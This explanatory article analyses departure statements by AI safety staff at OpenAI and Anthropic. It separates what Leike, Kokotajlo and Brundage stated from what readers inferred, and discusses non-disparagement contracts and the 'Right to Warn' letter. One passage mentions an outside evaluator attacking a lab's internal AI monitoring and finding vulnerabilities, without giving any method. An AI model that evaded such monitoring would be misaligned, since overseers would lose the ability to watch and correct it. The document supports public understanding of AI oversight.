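# Vague resignation statements by AI safety staff and what outsiders can infer from them

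## What is a departure statement, and what makes one vague?

A departure statement is a public message in which someone leaving a company explains or comments on leaving. Jan Leike, head of alignment at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published one on the social network X in May 2024. He wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ...". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the post in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Leike's sentence is vague because it could equally well describe a skipped test, a budget cut, or a long run of small decisions, none of them alarming on its own.

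OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. Much of the argument about these companies concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, covering all or almost all cognitive tasks, and classes AGI as hypothetical. People who leave frontier labs use the term loosely. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage called it "an overloaded phrase" and said that by being ready for AGI he meant being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely.

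### The main cases

Five departure statements, three from 2024 and two from 2026, supply most of the evidence on what outsiders can learn from such messages.

| Author | Role | Employer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Member of the governance team | OpenAI | April 2024 |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-lead of the Superalignment team | OpenAI | May 2024 |
| Miles Brundage | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | OpenAI | October 2024 |
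| Mrinank Sharma | Lead of the Safeguards Research Team | Anthropic | February 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher | Anthropic | September 2026 |

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, according to Fortune (2024), and Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* identifies his team. A separate Fortune article (2024) covered Brundage's exit in October 2024. Hawley's *A 'World in Peril'* (2026) reported Sharma's resignation the day after it happened. Coxon posted on 8 September 2026, according to Huamani (2026).

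SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) places Coxon on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns patterns from large amounts of data, and it requires the most computation. Coxon therefore helped to build the models and, unlike the other four, did not work on safety, so his case is useful mainly as a comparison.

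The messages took different forms. Leike and Coxon posted threads on X. Kokotajlo put a sentence on his profile page at LessWrong, a discussion forum, while Brundage published a long set of questions and answers in his newsletter. Mrinank Sharma wrote a letter to colleagues and then shared it publicly. He said in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had not expected so many people to read the letter and had "just wished to say goodbye". What these people later told journalists is separate evidence, because by then they had seen the public reaction and were answering someone else's questions.

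### What safety staff do

"Safety" covers several jobs inside a frontier lab. Leike worked on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems use their abilities as people intend. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the Superalignment team, which the company formed in July 2023 to work on AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that the alignment methods of the time relied on people to supervise the AI, and that people would not be able to supervise systems far smarter than themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. The company gave the project four years but dissolved the team after ten months.

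Safeguards work aims to keep a system from causing harm. When Anthropic introduced Sharma's team on its Alignment Science Blog, it said the team would work on jailbreak robustness (a model's resistance to prompts designed to get around its protections), automated red teaming (using software to attack a model and find its weak points), and monitoring for misuse or misalignment.

Policy and governance staff work on company and government rules and decisions. Brundage's teams started OpenAI's programme of testing by outside experts and led the work on its first several system cards, in which a lab reports how it tested a model and what it found to be the model's limits. In his last role there, he advised executives and the board.

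A person's job limits what they could have learned first-hand. A safeguards researcher would normally know how well a particular model resisted attacks, but might never see a budget. An adviser to the board might know the budget well without having run any of the tests. Outsiders can usually confirm someone's job, so the job is a sensible first thing to check when a departure statement contains little else.

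### Why outsiders rely on insiders

A lab can train a model and use it for its own research long before any customer sees it. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties to disclose apply mainly when a company releases a system, and governments and the public "generally lack fundamental visibility" into what labs run internally.

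*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines two of the newer sets of rules. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a company uses each model, including to develop other models. Neither specifies what information about internal systems a company must make public.

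In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the protections work, and that employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signatories were campaigning for more freedom to speak, so they had an interest in stressing their own importance. But the two papers from 2026, which start from the regulations, reach much the same conclusion about how little outsiders can see.

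The dependence is not total, and it was probably smaller in 2024. Brundage wrote on leaving that there was no large gap between the capabilities inside labs and those already available to the public. If he was right, any secrets a departing employee knew that year were more likely to concern decisions than much more capable models. Companies also volunteer information. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and that a staff member of the outside evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that OpenAI had told journalists about a model it began training on 28 August 2026, significantly more powerful than its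 best public one. In these cases, though, the company decides what to reveal and when, while a former employee may know about something the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

### What is missing from a vague statement

A departure statement is vague when its author criticises or warns but gives few or no details that an outsider could check. When Sutskever left OpenAI, days before Leike's post, he wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". His message also gave little detail, but it isn't vague in this sense because he made no complaint in it.

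The details that matter most are the event, the time, the decision-maker, the system and the size of the problem. Leike's sentence about shiny products contains almost none of them. He named no event or model, and his only indication of time was "over the past years". The subject of the sentence is "safety culture and processes", so it doesn't identify who neglected them, though elsewhere in the thread he wrote of disagreeing with "OpenAI leadership". Readers also can't tell whether safety work lost a little of its priority or most of it.

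Vagueness comes in degrees. Suppose that someone leaves an imaginary AI company and has one complaint to make. It could take any of these forms:

1. "The company has stopped taking safety seriously."
2. "This spring, management released a model before the safety team had finished testing it."
3. "On 3 March the chief executive approved the release of Model K, although the safety team had run only 11 of the 40 tests that our published policy requires."

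An outsider can do very little with the first version, because two employees could agree on every fact about the company and still disagree over whether the statement is true. The second version gives an event, a rough date and a general idea of who made the decision. A journalist could list the models the company released that spring and ask whether testing was complete for each, but still wouldn't know the size of the problem, since the team might have had one minor test left or nearly all of them. With the third version, the journalist can read the policy, look for the tests in Model K's system card and ask the chief executive a yes-or-no question.

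The third version is also better for the company, at least if it has a good answer. It might reply that the other 29 tests duplicated work on an earlier model, or that the policy allows exceptions. Nobody can rebut "stopped taking safety seriously" that way. But each added detail increases the author's risk, because it could turn out to be wrong or a contract may forbid them to reveal it.

Detail makes a claim checkable but not necessarily true, since a person can misremember or invent a date. The vague first version could be an honest summary of a dozen incidents as serious as the one in the third. It could also come from someone who had no particular incident in mind and just disliked the company's direction.

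Length is a poor guide to how specific a statement is. Brundage's post runs to thousands of words and is quite precise about his personal reasons for leaving, including the limits on what he could publish. He also says he told executives and the board what the "gaps" in OpenAI's readiness were, but he doesn't list them publicly. A statement can therefore explain in detail why its author left without specifying what is wrong with the company. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and PC Gamer labelled it a "vaguepost".

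### Three conclusions that readers draw

When a statement is vague, readers guess at what it leaves out. They may conclude that the author disagreed with the company's leadership, that the company broke a rule or a promise, or that the author saw a dangerous AI system. Commentators easily move from one of these conclusions to another, but each needs its own evidence.

Disagreement is the easiest to establish, because authors are reporting their own opinions. Leike's statement that he and OpenAI's leadership had differed over core priorities until "we reached a breaking point" was good evidence that they had. People can misdescribe their motives, but no hidden document is needed to support the claim. A disagreement doesn't show who was right, and sensible people can differ over how much of a company's money and computing power safety research should get.

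To show that a company broke a rule or a promise, you need to know its exact wording as well as what the company did. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. Someone who remembers this as 20% of all the computing power OpenAI would ever own could accuse the company of a breach that never happened. Often there is no rule. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated, so a lab may do something its own staff think reckless without breaking any law.

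An organisation can be under pressure to do something and not do it, but readers can quickly infer wrongdoing from a statement about pressure. Sharma wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and PC Gamer took this to imply that the company might be departing from its principles to compete. That reading is possible, and the magazine hedged it. Coxon distinguished between pressure and action the day after his own post, when he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and that his concern was about the future.

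The conclusion that an author saw a dangerous system requires the most assumptions. A particular model must exist, the author must have had access to it or to its test results, and something in its behaviour must have been alarming. Readers have sometimes assumed all this without evidence. After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Ilya Sutskever largely disappeared from public view. Fortune (2024) reported that "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain among people who follow AI. The question presupposes that he saw something, but he had not said so, and in his farewell message six months later he expressed confidence in the company.

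Any of the three can be true without the others. A researcher may resign over the pace of development at a company that has kept every promise. A safety team may discover that a model gives real help to people building weapons, and everyone may agree to withhold it, as company policy requires. The detailed but imaginary complaint about Model K, if true, would show that the company broke its policy, but not that the model was dangerous, since it might have passed all 29 of the skipped tests.

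## What did Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage actually say?

In 2024 Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage each explained publicly why they were leaving OpenAI. They made quite different claims, though journalists have often mentioned them together as signs of the same trouble at the company. Readers have also drawn some conclusions from their statements that the three men didn't express.

### Stating and suggesting

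An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it and can deny without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of someone who replies "I have to work" to a party invitation and is understood to be declining. The person could add that they might get away early, which would remove the suggestion but leave the original sentence true.

The philosopher Paul Grice coined the term "implicature". In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that listeners work out implicatures by assuming that the speaker is trying to cooperate. He divided cooperation into four groups of maxims, which the University of Washington handout *Grice* lists as quantity, quality, relation and manner. Roughly, a cooperative speaker gives the right amount of information, says only what they have evidence for, stays relevant and is clear.

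The maxim of quantity is that speakers should say as much as is needed, and no more. "Some athletes smoke" therefore suggests that not all athletes do, since a speaker who knew that all of them smoked should have said so. Similarly, Leike wrote in his thread that during his team's last months it was "sometimes" struggling for computing power, which suggests "not always". Readers can reasonably suppose that the team had enough at other times, though Leike could have added "in fact, nearly every week" without contradicting himself.

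The maxim of quantity is harder to apply when a whole statement contains very little. Readers who believe the author is free to speak will assume the statement includes the worst thing the author knows, while readers who believe the author is holding back will assume there is something worse. Grice's theory allows for both, because speakers may openly decline to cooperate or find that two maxims clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes one such clash, between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without enough evidence. A researcher who suspects that managers are neglecting safety, but can't prove it, might choose a general phrase for this reason.

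Speakers can also break a maxim so obviously that the listener looks for a hidden meaning. The encyclopedia entry *Conversational Implicature* gives the example of a teacher who, asked about a student applying for a philosophy job, replies only that she "reads a lot". The listener concludes that the teacher has nothing better to say about her. People who look for hidden criticism in a polite resignation letter are reading it the same way. They are sometimes right, but on Grice's account a writer implies criticism only if they expect readers to work it out. Without that expectation, the criticism is only the reader's inference.

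You can check whether an author stated something by adding a denial and seeing whether the result contradicts itself. "I disagreed with the leadership about core priorities, but we agreed about core priorities" is a contradiction, so Leike stated the disagreement. "Safety culture took a backseat, but the company broke no rule" is consistent, so he did not state that OpenAI had broken a rule, even if some readers think he hinted at it.

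### Leike: a long disagreement and a shortage of computing power

Leike's first message, posted on Tuesday 14 May 2024, was just "I resigned", as Fortune reported. He didn't give his reasons until that Friday. A running log of the week's events on LessWrong, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, began with the remark that the reasons were unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI".

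OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-4o, the day before, and commenters there tried to explain the timing. One speculated that the company had arranged the release to distract from the departures. The same commenter added that Leike and Sutskever might have chosen the date themselves to take advantage of the attention. Nobody had enough information to rule out either explanation.

The thread of 17 May was much fuller. Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for his research. He had disagreed with its leadership over "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a "breaking point". He thought the company should spend much more of its "bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models, and he named the areas that needed it:

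- security
- monitoring
- preparedness
- safety
- adversarial robustness, meaning a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave
- alignment, including the alignment of AI smarter than people
- confidentiality
- societal impact

Leike wrote that he was "concerned" the company was not on a trajectory to get these problems right. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. It was sometimes short of computing power, and its research was getting harder to do. He called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by asking OpenAI's employees to change the company's culture and told them, "I am counting on you."

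Leike listed several areas, but together they cover most of what safety, security and policy staff do at a frontier lab. He didn't say which area was in the worst state, or how much bandwidth each was getting. "Much more" could mean a rise from 2% of the company's effort to 10%, or from 20% to 50%.

Outsiders have the best chance of checking the complaint about computing power, because it concerns a known team, a resource that companies measure, and a period of a few months. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could compare what the team requested with what it received. They could also compare what it received with the 20% of its existing computing power that OpenAI publicly promised to this work in 2023.

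The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* (2024) set Leike's complaint beside OpenAI's promise and concluded that "apparently, that promise was not kept". That goes further than Leike, who didn't mention the promise in his thread. A team can receive everything it was promised and still need more. The promise also covered four years, so a shortage of a few months in the first year would not break it. A later CNBC report, republished by NBC DFW as *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024), left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger than it was. Later reporting is needed to establish whether OpenAI kept its promise, because Leike's thread doesn't show it.

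The sentence about shiny products is a different kind of claim. Suppose an investigator had full access to OpenAI and found that spending on safety had doubled every year while spending on products had tripled. Leike could say this proved his point because safety's share had shrunk, and OpenAI could say it refuted him because spending on safety was higher than ever. They would agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as putting safety in the back seat. Yet Goldman and Kahn used this sentence for their headline, and later articles about other people's departures repeated it.

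OpenAI's reply was just as general. According to NBC DFW, Altman said that he was sad to see Leike leave and that the company had more work to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then posted a joint statement with Altman saying that the company had "raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI". According to the LessWrong log, the statement "doesn't really say anything". If Leike had specified what fraction of the promised computing power his team received, OpenAI would have found it harder to answer without giving its own figure.

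When Leike criticised the company, he didn't point to a particular model, test, launch or decision, or describe anything an AI system had done. His phrase "inherently dangerous" was about the kind of work, and someone could believe that after reading a few papers, without ever having worked at a lab. His other worry was about "the next generations of models", which did not yet exist or were not yet finished. The thread is good evidence of a serious disagreement and some evidence of a shortage.

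### Kokotajlo: a forecast about the company

Kokotajlo wrote on his LessWrong profile that he left OpenAI because of "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He originally gave no other explanation.

The sentence combines a fact about him with a prediction about the company. He had lost confidence in OpenAI, and he is the best witness to that. He predicted that OpenAI would not behave responsibly when it or someone else was close to building AGI. He may have had excellent reasons for this doubt, but he didn't accuse the company of anything it had already done.

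Predictions usually rest on experience, so the sentence does suggest that something in OpenAI's past conduct had disappointed him. Kokotajlo said a little more to the news site Vox in May 2024, in remarks that The Decoder reproduced. He had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would "behave more responsibly" as it got closer to AGI, but it "slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen", and he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

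Kokotajlo's hope that the company would behave "more" responsibly suggests that he probably thought it could already do better. He was disappointed because that improvement never came. Leike described a decline, with research getting harder and products taking priority over safety. The two accounts are compatible, but neither confirms the other.

Kokotajlo's words "slowly" and "gradually" suggest that he lost trust over time rather than after a single shocking discovery. They don't rule one out, because a person can lose trust over two years and still have seen something alarming along the way. But he doesn't describe leaving after watching a frightening demonstration.

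He also changed his target a little between the two versions. In the profile, he doubted how the company would behave. To Vox, he spoke of its leaders' "ability", which could mean their competence, their honesty or their capacity to hold back while competitors raced ahead. These are different problems, and the last might not be any particular person's fault.

Outsiders can check very little of this. "Many of us" is a claim about other employees, so a journalist could ask them, though Kokotajlo gave no names or numbers. Nobody can test the prediction until AGI arrives, and even then people would have to agree on what counted as AGI and what counted as responsible. Kokotajlo didn't describe the conduct that changed his mind. The Decoder noted that confidentiality terms from when he was hired still prevented him from telling everything, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had nothing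 to report.

Commentators soon used the forecast to interpret other events. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, quoted Kokotajlo's loss of trust without the word "gradually", then turned to the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. It wrote that, at the time, it was "perhaps possible" to read that episode as pure corporate politics. The phrase "at the time" suggests, without stating it, that this reading is no longer possible. Kokotajlo's remark shows that the directors weren't alone in distrusting the leadership, but it adds no facts about why they acted.

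### Brundage: "ready" and "on track"

Brundage published his post on Wednesday 23 October 2024, while he still worked at OpenAI. His last day was that Friday. He said he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry, and he gave three considerations without ranking them.

His first reason was opportunity cost. He lacked time for research he thought important, and OpenAI had become so prominent, with so many people reviewing what it published, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He said he had not always agreed with the company's approach to reviewing publications, but that some limits were reasonable in industry and he had helped write several versions of its policies. Still, the constraints had "become too much" for him. His second reason was bias. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with the people in it, and he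 thought the public was right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest. His third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do, including telling executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do to prepare for AGI.

He then asked how ready OpenAI and the world were, and answered that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't either. Out of context, this sounds like a warning. Readers expect a departing adviser to mention things relevant to his leaving, so they are likely to infer that he was contradicting his bosses, or that OpenAI was failing at something it should have finished.

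Brundage addressed both inferences in his next sentence. He didn't think the statement was "controversial" among OpenAI's leadership. If he was right, it revealed no disagreement. He also wrote that whether the company and the world were "on track to be ready at the relevant time" was a different question. They could be unready now and still be on schedule. In Grice's terms, Brundage cancelled the implicatures, meaning that he saw what people would read into his words and told them not to.

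Brundage's claim about the leadership was only his own impression, and he quoted nobody. It is still fairly credible, because he thanked many people, including chief executive Altman, for comments on earlier drafts, so Altman had at least had a chance to object. On the second point, Brundage never said that OpenAI was on track. He called the answer "a complex function" of safety culture, regulation, AI capabilities and the difficulty of the problem. He considered recent additions to the board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

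Brundage probably wasn't confident that OpenAI would be ready in time. If he had been, he could easily have said so in the post, and it would have pleased his employer. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the company was behaving recklessly.

### How journalists reported Brundage's sentence

None of the headlines below had room for either qualification, but they left readers with different impressions. The Verge's *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024) kept the point that Brundage was talking about the whole industry. The headline of Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s AGI Czar Quits*, in Futurism, continued "Saying the Company Isn't ready For What It's Building", which narrows the claim to OpenAI. Putting this right after "Quits" also suggests that he left because the company wasn't ready, which was not among the reasons he gave. McKay's headline, *Senior OpenAI Policy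 Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*, left out the warning.

The articles themselves had more space, and ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* (2024) quoted both qualifications and the remark about substantial gaps. The Verge called the sentence a "stark warning" but quoted both qualifications. It omitted only the remark about the gaps, which made its account milder than the original in that respect. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that the leadership would probably agree but left out the distinction between being ready and being on track. NBC DFW quoted the sentence with neither qualification.

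Al-Sibai misreported Brundage's post. He wrote that the leadership would not find his statement controversial, but she wrote that he had "shared his outlook with OpenAI's leadership". Her version suggests that he warned his bosses and then resigned, whereas he described bosses who already agreed with him. He did say elsewhere in the post that he had advised executives about gaps, and she may have confused the two passages.

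Later retellings also left out the qualifications. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article about a different departure, summarised Brundage's exit by quoting the sentence about readiness without them. It added that his mention of publishing limits suggested that OpenAI was restricting what he could say about AI risks. Brundage had complained that he couldn't publish on all the topics important to him, but he didn't say that the blocked topics were risks.

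### Looking for criticism in a polite post

Some readers thought that Brundage was being tactful and tried to work out what he really meant. For example, Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article published at the time, quoted his qualifications in full but still treated the post as worrying. It paraphrased the passage on publication limits as "OpenAI was policing his publications too harshly". It also quoted a post on X about his claim to have already advised executives and the board. The poster argued that Brundage would surely have new advice in future, so if he was finished advising them, he must have seen that "they weren't listening".

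That is possible, but other explanations fit just as well. Brundage had written that he had told them "a fair amount", and an adviser may reasonably feel that a sixth year of advice would add less than the first. Brundage wrote only that he told the board what the gaps were. By the denial test, this doesn't show how the board responded, because he could have added either that it acted on most of them or that it ignored him without contradicting himself.

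His message to colleagues, which Obsolete also reproduced, is more pointed than the public essay. Some people had told him they were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns. He noticed that this assumed speaking up carries "big costs", and replied that people almost always overestimate them. He warned that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink", and said employees had an obligation to speak their minds. He was evidently aware that some colleagues were reluctant to do so, but he did not say that anyone had been punished.

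In May Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes" had taken a backseat. In October Brundage used the same phrase, writing that he was excited to see OpenAI continue to "ramp up investment in safety culture and processes". He may have been answering Leike, or the phrase may have been common at the company. Both men could have been right, because investment can rise quickly from a low level. But anyone who cites them as two witnesses to the same decline has to explain why Brundage described an improvement.

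OpenAI had moved Brundage's economic research team under a new chief economist, and other senior hires had already taken over parts of his earlier policy work. Meyer wondered whether this had been the "final straw", while acknowledging that Brundage had not mentioned it as a reason. Frustration with such changes would be as good a reason to leave as alarm about safety, and outsiders could not tell from the post whether Brundage left for either reason or simply because he wanted to publish more.

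### What each of them stood to gain

Someone who resigns may criticise a former employer, or be polite about it, because of their next job. Leike went on to join Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which benefits when OpenAI looks careless. He didn't say in the thread whether he had already chosen his next employer. But he ended it by urging OpenAI's staff to change the company from within and didn't suggest that they leave, which makes it less likely that he was trying to help a rival.

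Kokotajlo became executive director of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of advanced AI. An organisation that warns about AGI can gain attention because its director left OpenAI in protest. In the spring of 2024, though, he had a financial incentive to keep quiet. He said he had given up an amount equal to at least 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement, which would have forbidden him to criticise the company.

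Brundage had the most obvious reasons to be polite. He planned to start or join a nonprofit, and OpenAI had offered it funding, free use of its models through its API, and early access to new ones. The company had assured him that it would not review his publications in return. He had not yet accepted, because he worried that the offers might compromise his independence "and/or perception of independence". But wanting the public to see him as independent also gave him some reason to criticise the company he had just left.

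Obsolete suggested a less selfish reason for Brundage's restraint. If he thought OpenAI could still improve, a harsh farewell might do harm by discouraging safety-minded people from working there. His post gives this idea some support. He raised the question of whether people should work at OpenAI, answered "in many/most cases, yes", and said he considered safety and security work there particularly valuable. But the theory is hard to test, because he would have written the same thing if he simply thought well of OpenAI.

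None of these interests shows that an author was insincere, but they matter most for judging tone. An outsider might discount Leike's phrase "shiny products" a little and allow that Brundage may have been more worried than he sounded. The claim about computing power is no harder to check because of them.

### Is "vague" a fair label?

Kokotajlo's profile sentence fully fits the definition of a vague statement. It makes his state of mind clear but gives no detail about the company that an outsider could check. In his remarks to Vox, he gave some sense of how his opinion had changed, but he still described no event.

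Most of Leike's thread is vague. The exception is his complaint about computing power, though he gave no figures. As with a statement that a company "released a model this spring before the tests were finished", an investigator would know where to start looking.

Brundage's statement was only partly vague. He gave detailed reasons for leaving, defined what he meant by being ready for AGI, and explained which conclusions he did not want readers to draw. Some of what he wrote is easy to check, such as that OpenAI was breaking up his AGI Readiness team and moving its members elsewhere. Readers can also look for a paper on levels of AI capability that he hoped to publish with the company. He was vague only about the gaps in OpenAI's readiness, which he called substantial but didn't list. His general remarks about companies cutting corners on safety don't identify those gaps, because he wrote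 that the point was "not a comment specifically about OpenAI".

The table sorts the main claims by the three conclusions readers tend to draw. A conclusion is marked "Stated" if denying it would contradict the author's own words.

| Author and claim | The author disagreed with the company | The company broke a rule or promise | The author saw a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike: differed with the leadership over core priorities | Stated | No support | No support |
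| Leike: his team was sometimes short of computing power | Suggested | Possible; depends on what OpenAI delivered of its 20% promise | No support |
| Leike: safety took a backseat to products | Stated, as a criticism of priorities | No support without a specific rule | No support |
| Leike: building smarter-than-human machines is inherently dangerous | No support; OpenAI's leaders could agree | No support | No support; the claim is about a kind of technology |
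| Kokotajlo: lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI | Stated, as distrust | No support; the claim is a forecast | No support |
| Kokotajlo: it slowly became clear to many of us that conduct would not improve | Suggested, for colleagues as well | No support without a specific act | No support |
| Brundage: publication constraints had become too much | Stated in part; he accepted that some limits were reasonable | No support | No support |
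| Brundage: no frontier lab is ready for AGI | No support; he thought the leadership would agree | No support | No support |
| Brundage: told executives and the board about gaps in readiness | Unclear; he didn't report their response | No support | No support |

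## Why do departing staff leave out the specifics?

There are at least six plausible reasons someone leaving a frontier lab might criticise it without giving details. They can overlap, but each would lead you to expect different things of the person leaving.

| Main reason | What you would expect |
|---|---|
| A contract forbids criticism | Silence or polite thanks rather than a vague complaint |
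| The facts are confidential | Open criticism made up of opinions, forecasts and public facts |
| The author fears for money, career or colleagues | Anonymous complaints, and more detail once the danger has passed |
| The author hopes to keep influence inside the company | A friendly tone in public and detailed criticism in private |
| The details would be dangerous to publish | A named problem, such as weak security, without the method of exploiting it |
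| There is no single incident to report | Words such as "gradually", and no dramatic revelation later |

Departing staff may leave out the specifics because of a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal non-public information but lets them give opinions and complain in general terms. Non-disparagement agreements are a less likely explanation, because they forbid all criticism, even when it is true and based on public information. "Safety took a backseat" would breach one, and so would a dated list of skipped tests. Someone who publishes a vague complaint has therefore probably not signed such an agreement, unless the company has released them from it or they have decided to take the risk.

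### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI gave many employees a large part of their pay as units that entitled them to a share of its profits. The paperwork they signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is usually only a promise not to sue, so new employees had little reason to worry about it. But the release OpenAI gave departing employees also contained confidentiality and non-disparagement terms.

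Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he left in April 2024. TIME put the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. Anyone who signed had to keep the agreement itself secret, so refusing left him free to tell people about its terms.

On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in Vox that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*). It forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and admitting that it existed was a breach. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, she wrote that people could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign or broke the terms after signing.

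Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the threat should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the post.

According to passages that Hasnain collected from Piper's follow-up article, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter telling departing employees with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Altman's signature was also on company documents that Vox obtained. Either man could have signed without reading every clause, so the documents don't prove what they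 knew. The dispute continued in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that a former researcher disputed Altman's account of the contracts.

OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement. It promised not to cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Kwon later told a group of senators much the same, according to NDTV. But OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock exchange, and staff could sell them only at events the company ran. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the company had not said whether it would exclude its critics from those sales.

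Non-disparagement terms explain little about the main cases from 2024. Kokotajlo had not signed them. Leike posted his thread on the day of Piper's first report, before OpenAI had released anyone from the terms, so if he had signed, the agreement did not stop him from posting. Brundage left five months after OpenAI changed its policy. The terms may better explain why others who left OpenAI before May 2024 published no criticism at all. Cullen O'Keefe, who had also left the company, said publicly that he had no non-disparagement obligations to it.

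In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic too had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in contracts outside the United States, though it had never tied them to vested equity. The company had started removing them that June. McCandlish said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. This makes it less likely that a non-disparagement clause shaped what Sharma or Coxon wrote two years later.

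### Why confidentiality outlasts the release

A company that releases someone from a non-disparagement agreement gives up its right to punish criticism but keeps its right to protect information. Saunders explained that this right can cover more than trade secrets, which are details of how a system works that a competitor could use to copy it. Confidential information can include anything non-public, such as internal discussions or safety measures that would give a competitor no advantage.

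He gave the example of a company whose staff say in meetings that they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions. An employee could not repeat this outside, although it reveals nothing about the technology. Most of the imaginary complaint about Model K would also be confidential. The company's testing policy is public, but the date of the chief executive's approval and the number of finished tests are not. An employee who removed the confidential details would be left with something close to "The company has stopped taking safety seriously."

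Kokotajlo's profile sentence, which he wrote when he was free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its confidential information, fits this pattern well.

Confidentiality does not excuse every omission. When Kokotajlo and others published their open letter in June 2024, Platformer accepted in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that contracts might explain why the charges felt "so thin", but complained that such letters had "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like". No agreement prevents a researcher from describing in general what a good testing policy would contain, or how much of a company's computing power should go to safety work.

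### What the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted

The thirteen people behind *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
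3. They would let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other methods had failed.

The fourth request went furthest, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that staff should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to go public.

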